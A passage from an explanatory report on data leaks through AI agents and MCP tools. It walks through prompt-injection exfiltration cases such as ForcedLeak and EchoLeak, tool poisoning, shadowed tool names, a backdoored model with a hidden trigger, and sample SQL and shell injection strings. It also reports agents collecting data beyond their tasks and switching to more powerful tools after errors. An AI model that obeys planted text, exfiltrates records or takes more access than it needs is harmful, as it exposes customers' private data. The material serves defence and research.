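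Not every open server holds data worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. However, one was connected to a company's CRM and let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Its owner had meant the server for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake. Many servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later.

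Padilla attributes the open servers more to defaults than to carelessness. The quickest way to create an MCP server leaves out authentication, and hosting services then give the server a public address, so a developer who only follows the instructions ends up with an open server.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register with the server without a person's approval. An attacker can register a program with a return address they control, then send a shop employee a link to the genuine login page. If the employee approves the request, the server sends the login code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token.

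The 119 servers were not a random sample and probably under-represent better-protected servers, because the researchers considered only servers that allow this kind of registration and had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls. Still, adding OAuth to a server evidently does not guarantee that its login is safe.

### Arguments that reach a database or a shell

A tool that passes its arguments on unchecked can let a caller change what the tool does. Suppose read_orders looks up orders in a database of the shop's own, and its programmer built the query by pasting the order number into a line of SQL, the language that databases use. A customer then gives the agent an odd-looking order number, which the model copies into the call:

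```
Call:    read_orders(order_id="5512' OR '1'='1")
Query:   SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '5512' OR '1'='1'
Result:  every order in the table
```

The quotation mark after 5512 ends the order number early, so the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the query matches every order. This attack, called SQL injection, works here even though the model only copied an order number from a message, as the shop intended, and followed no hidden instruction. The model might detect that the number is unusual, but the shop cannot rely on that.

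Padilla found this fault in a live MCP server called lectorium-corpus-mcp, which searches a collection of documents. A search containing a similar string returned a much larger reply than a normal search did, and Padilla reported the flaw without reading the reply's contents. The maintainer has since released a fix. Automated tests flagged injection faults on 38 of the 414 servers, but some of those results are based on indirect signs such as response times. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds by hand.

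The danger is greater when a tool passes an argument to a shell, the program that runs commands on a computer. If a tool creates invoices by running a command that ends in the order number, a caller could send `5512; cat customers.csv` as the number. The semicolon starts a second command, which prints the customer file. On some servers, a caller can run commands without this trick. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions indicated that they run shell commands.

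Web addresses need checking as well. The shop's fetch_web tool is meant to open a carrier's tracking page, but it runs inside the shop's network and may be able to open pages that outsiders cannot. On many cloud services, one internal address returns the machine's credentials. Padilla directed a tool on another server, epwforge, to that address, and the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for other requests. Padilla concluded that the tool could reach the credentials, but did not retrieve any. A delay is weaker evidence than a returned page because a blocked request can also be slow. In Unit 42's investment assistant, the page-reading tool had unrestricted network access, so a user could make it open a private server on the internal network by asking for a "news" site there.

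Attackers can also combine faults like these with deception of the model. In March 2026 the company Rein Security examined the AI shopping assistant of a large, unnamed retailer. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that the researchers first made the assistant's product-comparison feature retrieve outside content they controlled. The app checked for off-topic requests less strictly in its search field than in its chat window, so the researchers sent their instructions through the search field. They got the assistant to reveal details of its instructions and tools, then built an input that ran code of their choosing on the system behind it. They also found Google Maps keys in the app's traffic.

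The first step was prompt injection, but the unevenly filtered search field, the code execution and the exposed keys were ordinary software faults. Rein said it had seen no user data beyond its own test session, so the case shows how an attacker could gain access but does not show that customer records leaked. Outsiders cannot easily check Rein's account because the retailer is unnamed. Rein reported the flaws on 13 March and said the retailer had still not fixed them on 16 July.

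### Replies that contain whole records

Even a tool that checks the caller, the record and every argument can return too much. To correct the label on Ana's parcel, the shop agent needs one field:

```
Call:    read_customer(customer_id=311), to find a flat number
Result:  name, full address, email, phone, date of birth, notes on past complaints
```

A programmer who turns an existing API into a tool can easily expose customer data by passing everything the API returns into the model's context. On a website, the same programmer would choose which fields to display, and the rest would at least stay off the page.

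The extra fields an API returns can be more dangerous than personal details. When Carroll and Curry changed the lead_id on McHire, the reply included the applicant's contact data and a login token, which a restaurant manager reviewing the application did not need. With that token, they could have logged in to the site as the applicant and read the original chat.

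## How can planted text or a dishonest tool make an agent leak data?

An attacker who cannot call read_customer may still get the agent to call it, either by planting text the agent will read or by offering the shop a dishonest tool. The token is valid and the request is permitted, so the CRM returns the data, but the model then sends it to the wrong place.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

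A model can follow a command planted in a customer's email because it receives the email and the shop's instructions as one run of text. The host marks where the instructions end and the email begins, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight. This training makes the model less likely to follow commands in the email, but doesn't rule it out. An operating system can refuse to let a program open a file, but nothing comparable stops a model from acting on a sentence in an email.

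In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. He coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, which also mixes trusted and untrusted content. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the order number to the database separately, so that the database never reads the number as a command. A model has no separate input for data. Ana's "please check my order" is both data and an instruction that the shop wants the agent to act on.

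Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. In an indirect injection, the victim is the person using the agent. Developers who confuse the two attacks may dismiss injection as merely an embarrassment for the model's maker.

### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. The shop agent meets all three conditions, so a stranger's email could make it look up several customers and include their details in the reply. Allowing the agent to reply only to the sender would not prevent this, because the attacker is the sender.

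The three abilities can come from separate tools that are each harmless alone. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no single supplier can then check the combination. One server can also supply all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes that others could read.

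The outward channel is easy to overlook because it doesn't have to be a messaging tool. When a chat window displays an image, it requests the image from the address in the text. As with fetch_web, that address can contain data, such as a customer's phone number, which is sent as soon as the window tries to load the image. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it.

Willison lists such attacks on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others, going back to April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. But his three conditions apply only to data theft. Planted text could also make an agent cancel an order or grant a refund, which requires no outward channel.

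### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with its CRM. In July 2025 Noma Security reported that a stranger could extract CRM data from such an agent by filling in a form on a company's website. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead feature.

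Web-to-Lead puts a contact form on a company's site and saves each submission in the CRM as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* describes how Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's Description field. When an employee later asked the agent to work on that lead, the agent read the record and carried out the planted instructions along with the employee's request. It queried the CRM for sensitive information about leads and sent the results to the researchers' server in an image request.

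Salesforce's content security policy, which listed the domains its pages could contact, should have blocked the last step. But the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for $5, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*, and the policy then treated their server as trusted.

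An anonymous visitor wrote the instructions, but the agent read them from the company's own database. A company that treated only emails and web pages as text from outsiders would have missed this route of attack.

By 8 September 2025, Salesforce had begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also re-secured the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The fix stopped agents from sending data to untrusted addresses, but an agent could still follow instructions in a lead record. Hackread also relays advice to check existing leads for unusual submissions, since instructions planted before the fix would still be there.

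A list of trusted domains works only if attackers cannot collect data at any of them. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. By default, the agent could contact only listed domains, which included Anthropic's API. Researchers at Prompt Armor planted instructions containing a key to their own Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account through the permitted domain.

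### EchoLeak, ShareLeak and PipeLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker extract internal data by emailing a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail, files and chats. The recipient did not have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the planted instructions and put internal data into an image address. The browser's request for that image carried the data out through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

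In April 2026, Capsule Security published two more attacks that used text entered in forms. In ShareLeak, text in a SharePoint form made an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio read customer records and email them to an outsider. Microsoft had patched the flaw in January. PipeLeak, like ForcedLeak, reached an Agentforce agent through a lead form, but it sent the data out by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not control.

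Security researchers found and demonstrated these flaws, while criminals carried out the token thefts from Salesforce customers. Criminals may have had little reason to try planted text when stolen tokens gave them whole databases. A successful injection could also go unnoticed, because the agent uses its own token and appears to be working on an employee's request.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

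A tool's author can also plant text in the tool's description, an attack called tool poisoning. Because the model reads every tool's description, a server connected for one purpose can influence how the model uses all the other tools. A parcel-tracking tool's description might claim that company policy requires the model to send each customer's record to a certain address. The model could comply by using the shop's own send_email tool, without calling the tracking tool. Attackers can also place such text in the descriptions of a tool's arguments or in its results.

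In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often tool poisoning works. They connected agents to a hostile server and to an honest one that offered tools for handling files and making web requests. They planted a secret in a shared folder and set up another server to act as the attacker's. Each agent received a harmless request from its user. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven of the configurations used agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), and one used OpenAI's API directly.

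The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result. In most of the successful runs, the model made a call that served the attack, such as reading the secret file or naming the attacker's address. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of the total. That figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful runs the model called the hostile server's own tools. The researchers had programmed those tools only to record the call, whereas a real hostile server would have kept whatever the model sent.

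The choice of framework made little difference. In nine of the 12 configurations, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, and none checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. The rate was lower for the framework Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, mainly because it rejects two tools with the same name. Success rates varied much more between attack scenarios. Descriptions that switched to another language and presented the theft as a compliance step worked 66% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked.

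Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. Most of the false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason.

The researchers submitted five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected them all. The developers of the framework LangChain replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control a server that its documentation describes as trusted. This is a fair point, since any hostile software can harm the company that installs it. But a hostile description can also direct the agent to use its access to other servers, whereas an ordinary hostile program is limited to the access it has been given.

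### A tool that changes after approval

The shop may read a tool's description carefully, approve it and later receive a different one. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's current description with the earlier version. A host could detect the change by storing a digital fingerprint of each description when the user approves it.

This would not catch a tool whose code changes while its description stays the same. An outside developer published postmark-mcp, an MCP server for the email-sending service Postmark, and its first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security found that the next version sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The package had roughly 1,500 downloads a week. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

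If the shop had used this server for send_email, the developer would have received Ana's message about her flat number and all the other replies. The model would have called the right tool with the right arguments, and no planted text would have been involved. Only one of Willison's three conditions, access to private data, had to hold in the usual way, because the email already contained the data and the tool itself sent it to the developer.

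### A tool with a borrowed name

A hostile server can also offer a tool that looks like one the shop already uses. MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name. If both offer send_email and the model calls the hostile one, the attacker receives the message.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested this with one honest tool, which fetched and stored a dataset, and one tool from an attacker's server. They varied whether the attacker's tool copied the honest tool's name, whether it accepted the same arguments, and whether its description was unrelated, copied or embellished with claims of official approval. They ran each of the 12 combinations 50 times on each of five models.

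The models almost never chose the attacker's tool when it copied only the real tool's name. When it also copied the description and arguments, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked the user for clarification in the other 94%. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but this made no difference to the three models that always chose the attacker's tool.

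With a perfect copy, these models had nothing in the description to tell the tools apart, so random choice would have given a rate near 50%. The rate of 100% may reflect something incidental, such as the order in which the tools appeared. The results for tools with an unrelated name, a description claiming official approval and matching arguments are more informative. DeepSeek V3 chose these tools in 50% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%, Qwen3.7 Max in 20% and GPT-5.4 in 4%. A host that only rejects duplicate names would not block them.

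Claude Sonnet 5 avoided most of the wrong choices by asking questions, but the user then has to decide. An employee who sees two tools called send_email may not know which is genuine either, unless the host shows a verified identity for each provider.

### A tool that asks for the whole conversation

A tool normally sees only the arguments the model gives it. To obtain the rest of the context, the tool's author has to get the model to include it in those arguments. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write names and descriptions for tools that do this. The descriptions present the tool as a standard first step that needs the user's information to work correctly, and they contain no suspicious command.

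The researchers created 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and a few honest tools. In each round, the attacking model proposed tool descriptions, and an agent decided whether to use the tool and what to send it. A description scored 0 if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent used it, the description scored 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how closely the arguments matched the user's actual context. The training therefore rewarded descriptions that got the agent to use the tool and send it as much text as possible.

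On new simulated users, the agent chose the hostile tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's request and in 89% when it was the conversation history. The text it sent closely matched the original. The agent ran Qwen-3-8B, the same small model the researchers had used in training. When they tried the tool descriptions on six other models, including GPT-5.1, the selection rate ranged from 56% to 85%.

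In another test, Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the hostile tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases. This result is probably the better guide to a real product, though it assumes that someone has installed the tool. In the shop's case, a tool for "checking the tone" of replies could request the full conversation without seeming unreasonable, and so receive Ana's email, her address and everything else in it.

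Four detectors that examined the tool descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the hostile tools because they look for signs of injected commands, and these descriptions have none. Jia and colleagues also tested models trained to resist injection. When the target was the user's request, the training methods StruQ and SecAlign reduced how often an older Llama model selected the hostile tool from 43% to 8% and 10%, respectively. But the quality of the model's tool arguments, already poor at 3.55 on a ten-point scale, fell to 2.83 and 2.57. A third method, Meta-SecAlign, preserved more of the quality but gave almost no protection.

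### Descriptions written from the code

Because a tool's description can mislead the model without containing an order, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, built a system that replaces the description with a new one based on the tool's code. The system extracts the code that the tool actually uses, then removes comments and shortens long names, where the tool's author could hide misleading text. A language model writes a description from what remains. Finally, the system runs the tool on test tasks and deletes any claims in the description that turn out to be false.

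Agents using the new descriptions completed 4.3% more tasks on average across 52 tools, and each description cost about 1.3 cents to produce. The system was weaker against attackers who expected it. When Ye and colleagues put misleading names into the code itself, the attacks succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time over 15 rounds. A success rate of around half is still useful to an attacker, though Ye and colleagues regard the system as resilient because the rate did not rise steadily.

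The postmark-mcp developer put the malicious behaviour in the code, which Ye and colleagues assume attackers rarely do because malware scanners might find it. A description written from that code might have mentioned the hidden copy, but this would have helped only if the system had examined the new version and a person or the model had objected. The method also needs the source code, which a shop usually doesn't have when a supplier runs the server.

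### A model with a hidden trigger

The shop could leak data even without hostile tools if someone had tampered with the model. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who takes a freely available model, trains it to steal data and publishes it as a specialist assistant. The model behaves normally until a request contains certain words common in its field. It then reads the stored information about the user and sends it out in what looks like a web search.

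They trained three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each set of trigger words. The models made the planned sequence of calls in more than 94% of requests containing the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they did so in at most 0.3% of ordinary requests. Their scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tried the model would have little reason to suspect it.

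The attacker has already put the instructions into the model, so this attack does not require text from outsiders at the time of the theft. Removing the support mailbox would not protect the shop, although blocking requests to unknown addresses could. The risk mainly concerns companies that download a modified model from a source they cannot verify. Zhang and Pei's estimate of how much an attacker could collect over a long conversation is a calculation that assumes the user keeps cooperating.

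### How often do attacks succeed on recent models?

The model makes a large difference when the planted instructions are open commands. These are some of the results that Shaikh and Montaruli obtained in July 2026, when all the models faced the same scenarios:

| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
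| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones. But in 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model identified the text as an injection and then carried out the theft anyway, so a warning in a model's output does not mean the attack failed.

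A low rate may reflect poor tool use rather than good judgement, because a model that handles tools badly may also fail to carry out a theft. The researchers did not measure how well each model used its tools without an attack. The scenarios also came from published techniques, which may have been in the newer models' training data. An attacker who adapts the text to a particular model could succeed more often.

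Developers run adaptive tests of this kind. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the same report, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in the next version. Planted text often contains claims of authorisation, however, and the commentary also notes that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning such claims when it could not verify them.

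These numbers do not invalidate the ContextLeak results. Jia and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable to their tools, perhaps because they follow a tool's stated requirements more closely. Shaikh and Montaruli found the opposite trend among Anthropic's models. The two studies tested mostly different models, but the type of attack probably matters too. Developers can train a model to refuse an order to send a secret file to a stranger, but training it to refuse a plausible request for context is harder because honest tools also need context.

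### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Anyone can email the shop as often as they like, so the chance that one attempt works is only the starting point. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that they all fail. Taking the two coding figures as the chance of success per attempt gives these results:

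| Attempts | At 0.41% each | At 2.09% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | 34% | 88% |
| 200 | 56% | 99% |

This is why Willison considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure. If 5% of attacks get through, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are unlikely to be either. Suppose the 0.41% average came from 100 differently built agents, and attacks succeeded 41% of the time against one and never against the other 99. After 200 attempts on each, the attacker would almost certainly have compromised only the weak agent, or 1% of the agents instead of the 56% given by the formula. An attacker can also raise the odds by learning from each failure, and the shop can lower them by noticing the strange emails and blocking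 the sender.

An attacker who doesn't care which company they steal from can avoid most of this uncertainty by sending one email to each of 1,000 shops, and no shop would see more than one suspicious message. If the average chance of success is 0.41%, the expected number of successes is about four, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

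## Do agents take more personal data than their tasks need?

An agent can collect too much personal data even when nobody is attacking it and every tool works as intended. The shop agent might load a customer's whole history to answer a question about one parcel. Researchers tested agents running on ten language models, with no attacker involved. They found that all ten took data their tasks did not require, in 7% to 52% of cases depending on the model.

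### Acquisition and disclosure

An agent acquires data when a tool's result enters its context, and discloses data when it writes some of it into a tool call or an answer. The shop agent might load Ana's full record to find her flat number and then send her a short email about the label. Someone who checked only the email would find nothing wrong, even though the rest of her record would still be in the agent's context.

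*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital case in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 had to report two of a patient's laboratory values. The agent requested the patient's entire record but gave only the two values in its answer, so a test that checked only final answers would have passed it. When the researchers asked a follow-up question, the agent revealed the patient's national identity number.

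### How often agents acquire too much

PrivacyPeek has 1,182 test cases from 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and customer support. Each case gives the agent a harmless request, a set of invented records, and eight tools for reading data, listing files and sending messages. The agent can take at most six steps.

Before running any model, the researchers fixed a minimum scope for each case, which set out the sources, fields, dates and file formats the task required. An item was out of scope if the agent could complete the task correctly without it, even if it would have been useful as background or confirmation. The researchers also checked that every task could be completed without going outside its scope.

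The cases cover seven ways of acquiring too much:

| Behaviour | Example task | Out-of-scope data |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name | Check a patient's glucose and medication | A staff list showing that a doctor is on medical leave |
| Opening an unrelated file with a sensitive name | Check a patient's glucose | A password for the hospital's information system |
| Opening the same report in another format | Fetch a loan report as a text document | A spreadsheet that reveals an undisclosed offshore fund |
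| Reading records from other dates | Report today's vital signs | A past episode of low blood sugar |
| Requesting extra fields | Report two laboratory values | A national identity number and home address |
| Opening a file marked confidential | Review a case file before a trial | A judge's private notes |
| Gathering evidence for a sensitive inference | Report loyalty points and delivery status | Purchases suggesting that a customer is pregnant |

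In the extra-fields cases, the tool accepted either a list of fields or an asterisk for the whole record, so any agent that received the whole record had requested it.

The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Completed the task | Acquired out-of-scope data | Acquired it and revealed it in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 2.5% |
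| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 18.4% |

A test that checked only final answers would have missed about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's over-collection and more than nine tenths of Llama 3.3 70B's.

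Models that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more out-of-scope data, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. The range of rates was almost the same among completed tasks, from 7.6% to 53.9%, so giving up early doesn't fully explain the weaker models' low rates. But ten models from four developers are too few to show that capability causes over-collection. GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected less than half as often, so an agent can be useful without collecting as much out-of-scope data.

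Adding privacy instructions to the prompt reduced over-collection only somewhat. The strongest version told the agent never to expose sensitive data without authorisation and listed the protected categories, such as health and financial records. It lowered the over-collection rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all five models tested with it, more than half of the over-collection remained. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, these instructions concern exposing data and do not tell the agent to open fewer files or request fewer fields. An instruction that did so might reduce over-collection further.

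All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have replaced the Claude and GPT models among them. Tests of newer models measure related behaviour, but their results can't be compared directly with these rates.

### Three sources for the same fact

In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave agents an instruction about acquiring data. They tested five open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, on 55 invented tasks. Each task required one missing fact, which the agent could get by asking the user, consulting a public source or opening a confidential account.

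In one task, the agent needed to know the arrival terminal to book a ride from an airport. It could ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. All three sources gave the same terminal, so the agent gained nothing by opening the account.

The researchers varied the order of the sources and collected 3,300 valid runs for each model in each condition. A run was valid if the agent got the fact from at least one source and then carried out the requested action. On average, agents opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs. The rate ranged from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Gemma 4.

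An agent that picked one of the three sources at random would choose the confidential one 33% of the time. The models' average is close to that, which suggests that they gave confidentiality little weight. They did not choose at random, however. NVIDIA's Nemotron model, for example, opened the confidential source in 2% of runs about private communications and 73% of runs about biometric or genetic data.

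When the researchers told the agents that the user could not respond, the average rose to 45% and the differences between models narrowed, with rates from 42% to 49%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 10% to 42%, so its low rate had depended on having a user to ask. An agent that works through a shop's mailbox overnight often has no user available to respond. Telling the agents that the request was urgent had almost no effect.

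The researchers then made the user available again and tried two kinds of guidance. One was an instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient. The other was a label beside each source that rated its intrusiveness as minimal for asking the user, low for the public source and extreme for the confidential one.

| Guidance | Runs that opened the confidential source |
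|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Instruction only | 28.9% |
| Labels only | 22.7% |
| Instruction and correct labels | 14.9% |
| Instruction and inverted labels | 33.8% |

The instruction alone had little effect, and Qwen3.6 opened the confidential source slightly more often with it. Combining the instruction with the labels halved the average rate at which the models opened that source, and each of the five models had its lowest rate with both. The models may have needed the instruction to know which kind of source to prefer and the labels to identify it.

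In the last condition, the researchers swapped the labels for asking the user and opening the confidential account. The average rate rose above the level with no guidance, so the labels do more than remind a model about privacy. The models differed in how closely they followed the labels. Gemma 4 opened the confidential source no more often than with the instruction alone, while the rate for gpt-oss-120b more than doubled, from 8.3% to 17.7%. A careless or dishonest developer who labels their own tool could therefore steer an agent to a source it should avoid.

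### What agents pass on to other tools

Once data is in the context, the agent may copy it into calls to tools that do not need it. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this over-sharing in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each of 2,150 business tasks, they listed the private facts involved and the tools that needed each one. They then ran the agents on simulated business systems and checked what each tool received.

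Each fact that a called tool did not need counted as one opportunity to over-share. On the 1,150 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, GPT-5.5 over-shared in 18.4% of these opportunities and Claude Opus 4.7 in 18.5%. Rates across the nine models ranged from 16.5% to 28.6%, even though the models completed nearly all of the work correctly.

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to register a patient, take a payment, arrange a prescription and hand the case to an administrative team. The team needed only the status and the next steps, but GPT-5.5 also gave it the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and the last digits of a payment card. The agent had needed each of these facts at an earlier stage and did not remove them when it wrote the summary.

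Older tests found similar problems. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) found that web-browsing agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude sometimes used personal data they already had when the task didn't require it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found unnecessary private data in 81% to 88% of tool calls by three models from 2024.

Web agents can also disclose information without typing it. *SPILLage* (2026) counts clicks, form choices and browsing patterns as possible disclosures because the website can observe them. An agent that selects a maternity filter while shopping for a customer may reveal a pregnancy to the site.

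### Why agents take too much

Sometimes an agent takes more data than it needs because it has no narrower option, as with the shop's read_customer tool. PrivacyPeek excludes this cause by always offering a narrower request that is enough for the task, so its rates reflect the agents' own choices. Zhang and colleagues also summarise an earlier benchmark, AgentSCOPE, which tracked data throughout an agent's work. It found far more privacy violations than a check of final outputs did, and most arose when tools returned data.

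The way developers train and grade agents probably contributes too. Hu and colleagues observe that common tests of tool use mainly check whether the agent completes the task and calls the tools correctly. In such a test, an agent loses no points for reading extra files, and sometimes one of those files contains the answer.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training matters. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, measures whether agents choose tools with more power than the task requires. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens emails and files. Each of the 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone.

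The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards that favoured finishing with ordinary tools and penalised using a powerful one too soon. Its rate of unnecessary escalation fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Conventional safety training taught another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse far more harmful requests, but its escalation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is evidently a different skill from doing a legitimate task with limited access.

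Agents also turn to tools with broader access after tool calls fail. In ToolPrivBench, the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. In 13 scenarios it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in October 2026 and removed the errors for three small models. Without errors, two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With errors, they used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios. If the shop's order lookup timed out, an agent that behaved similarly might search the entire CRM instead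 of trying again. *GapLeak* (2026) reports a related effect, in which agents lacking a piece of information looked for it in more sensitive sources they were not authorised to use.

Parkinson and colleagues also tried adding labels that showed each tool's power. This mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool, because the agents tried all the ordinary ones once and then escalated. Telling agents to use minimal permissions and retry at the same level worked better with the labels than without them on most models. For Qwen3.5-397B, the combination raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

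These results complicate PrivacyPeek's finding that more capable models take more. Yang and colleagues classed 99 of their scenarios as data over-exposure, in which the powerful tools give access to more data than the task needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated in 1.0% of these, compared with 54.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Sonnet 4.6 is newer than the Claude models in PrivacyPeek and may behave better. The tests also differ, since a tool's description can make its excessive power obvious, while an extra file in a folder may look harmless. Some of Sonnet 4.6's low escalation rate also came from stopping early. In the rerun it completed only 19.9% of all scenarios, and it usually failed because it tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and gave up.

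Free-text fields also lead agents to include too much. Hu and colleagues found that when agents filled in fields called "message", "description" or "work_notes", more than 80% of the entries contained at least one fact that the recipient did not need. The rate of over-sharing was highest in support tickets, at 51% of opportunities. A notes box accepts anything in the agent's context, whereas a form with separate boxes for an order number and an address limits what the agent can send.

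### Tools that ask for too much

A tool's schema, the formal list of arguments it accepts, can invite over-sharing even when its developer means no harm. Suppose the carrier offers the shop agent a tool for reporting delivery problems, with optional arguments marked by a question mark:

```
report_problem(order_id, address, customer_name?, phone?, notes?)
```

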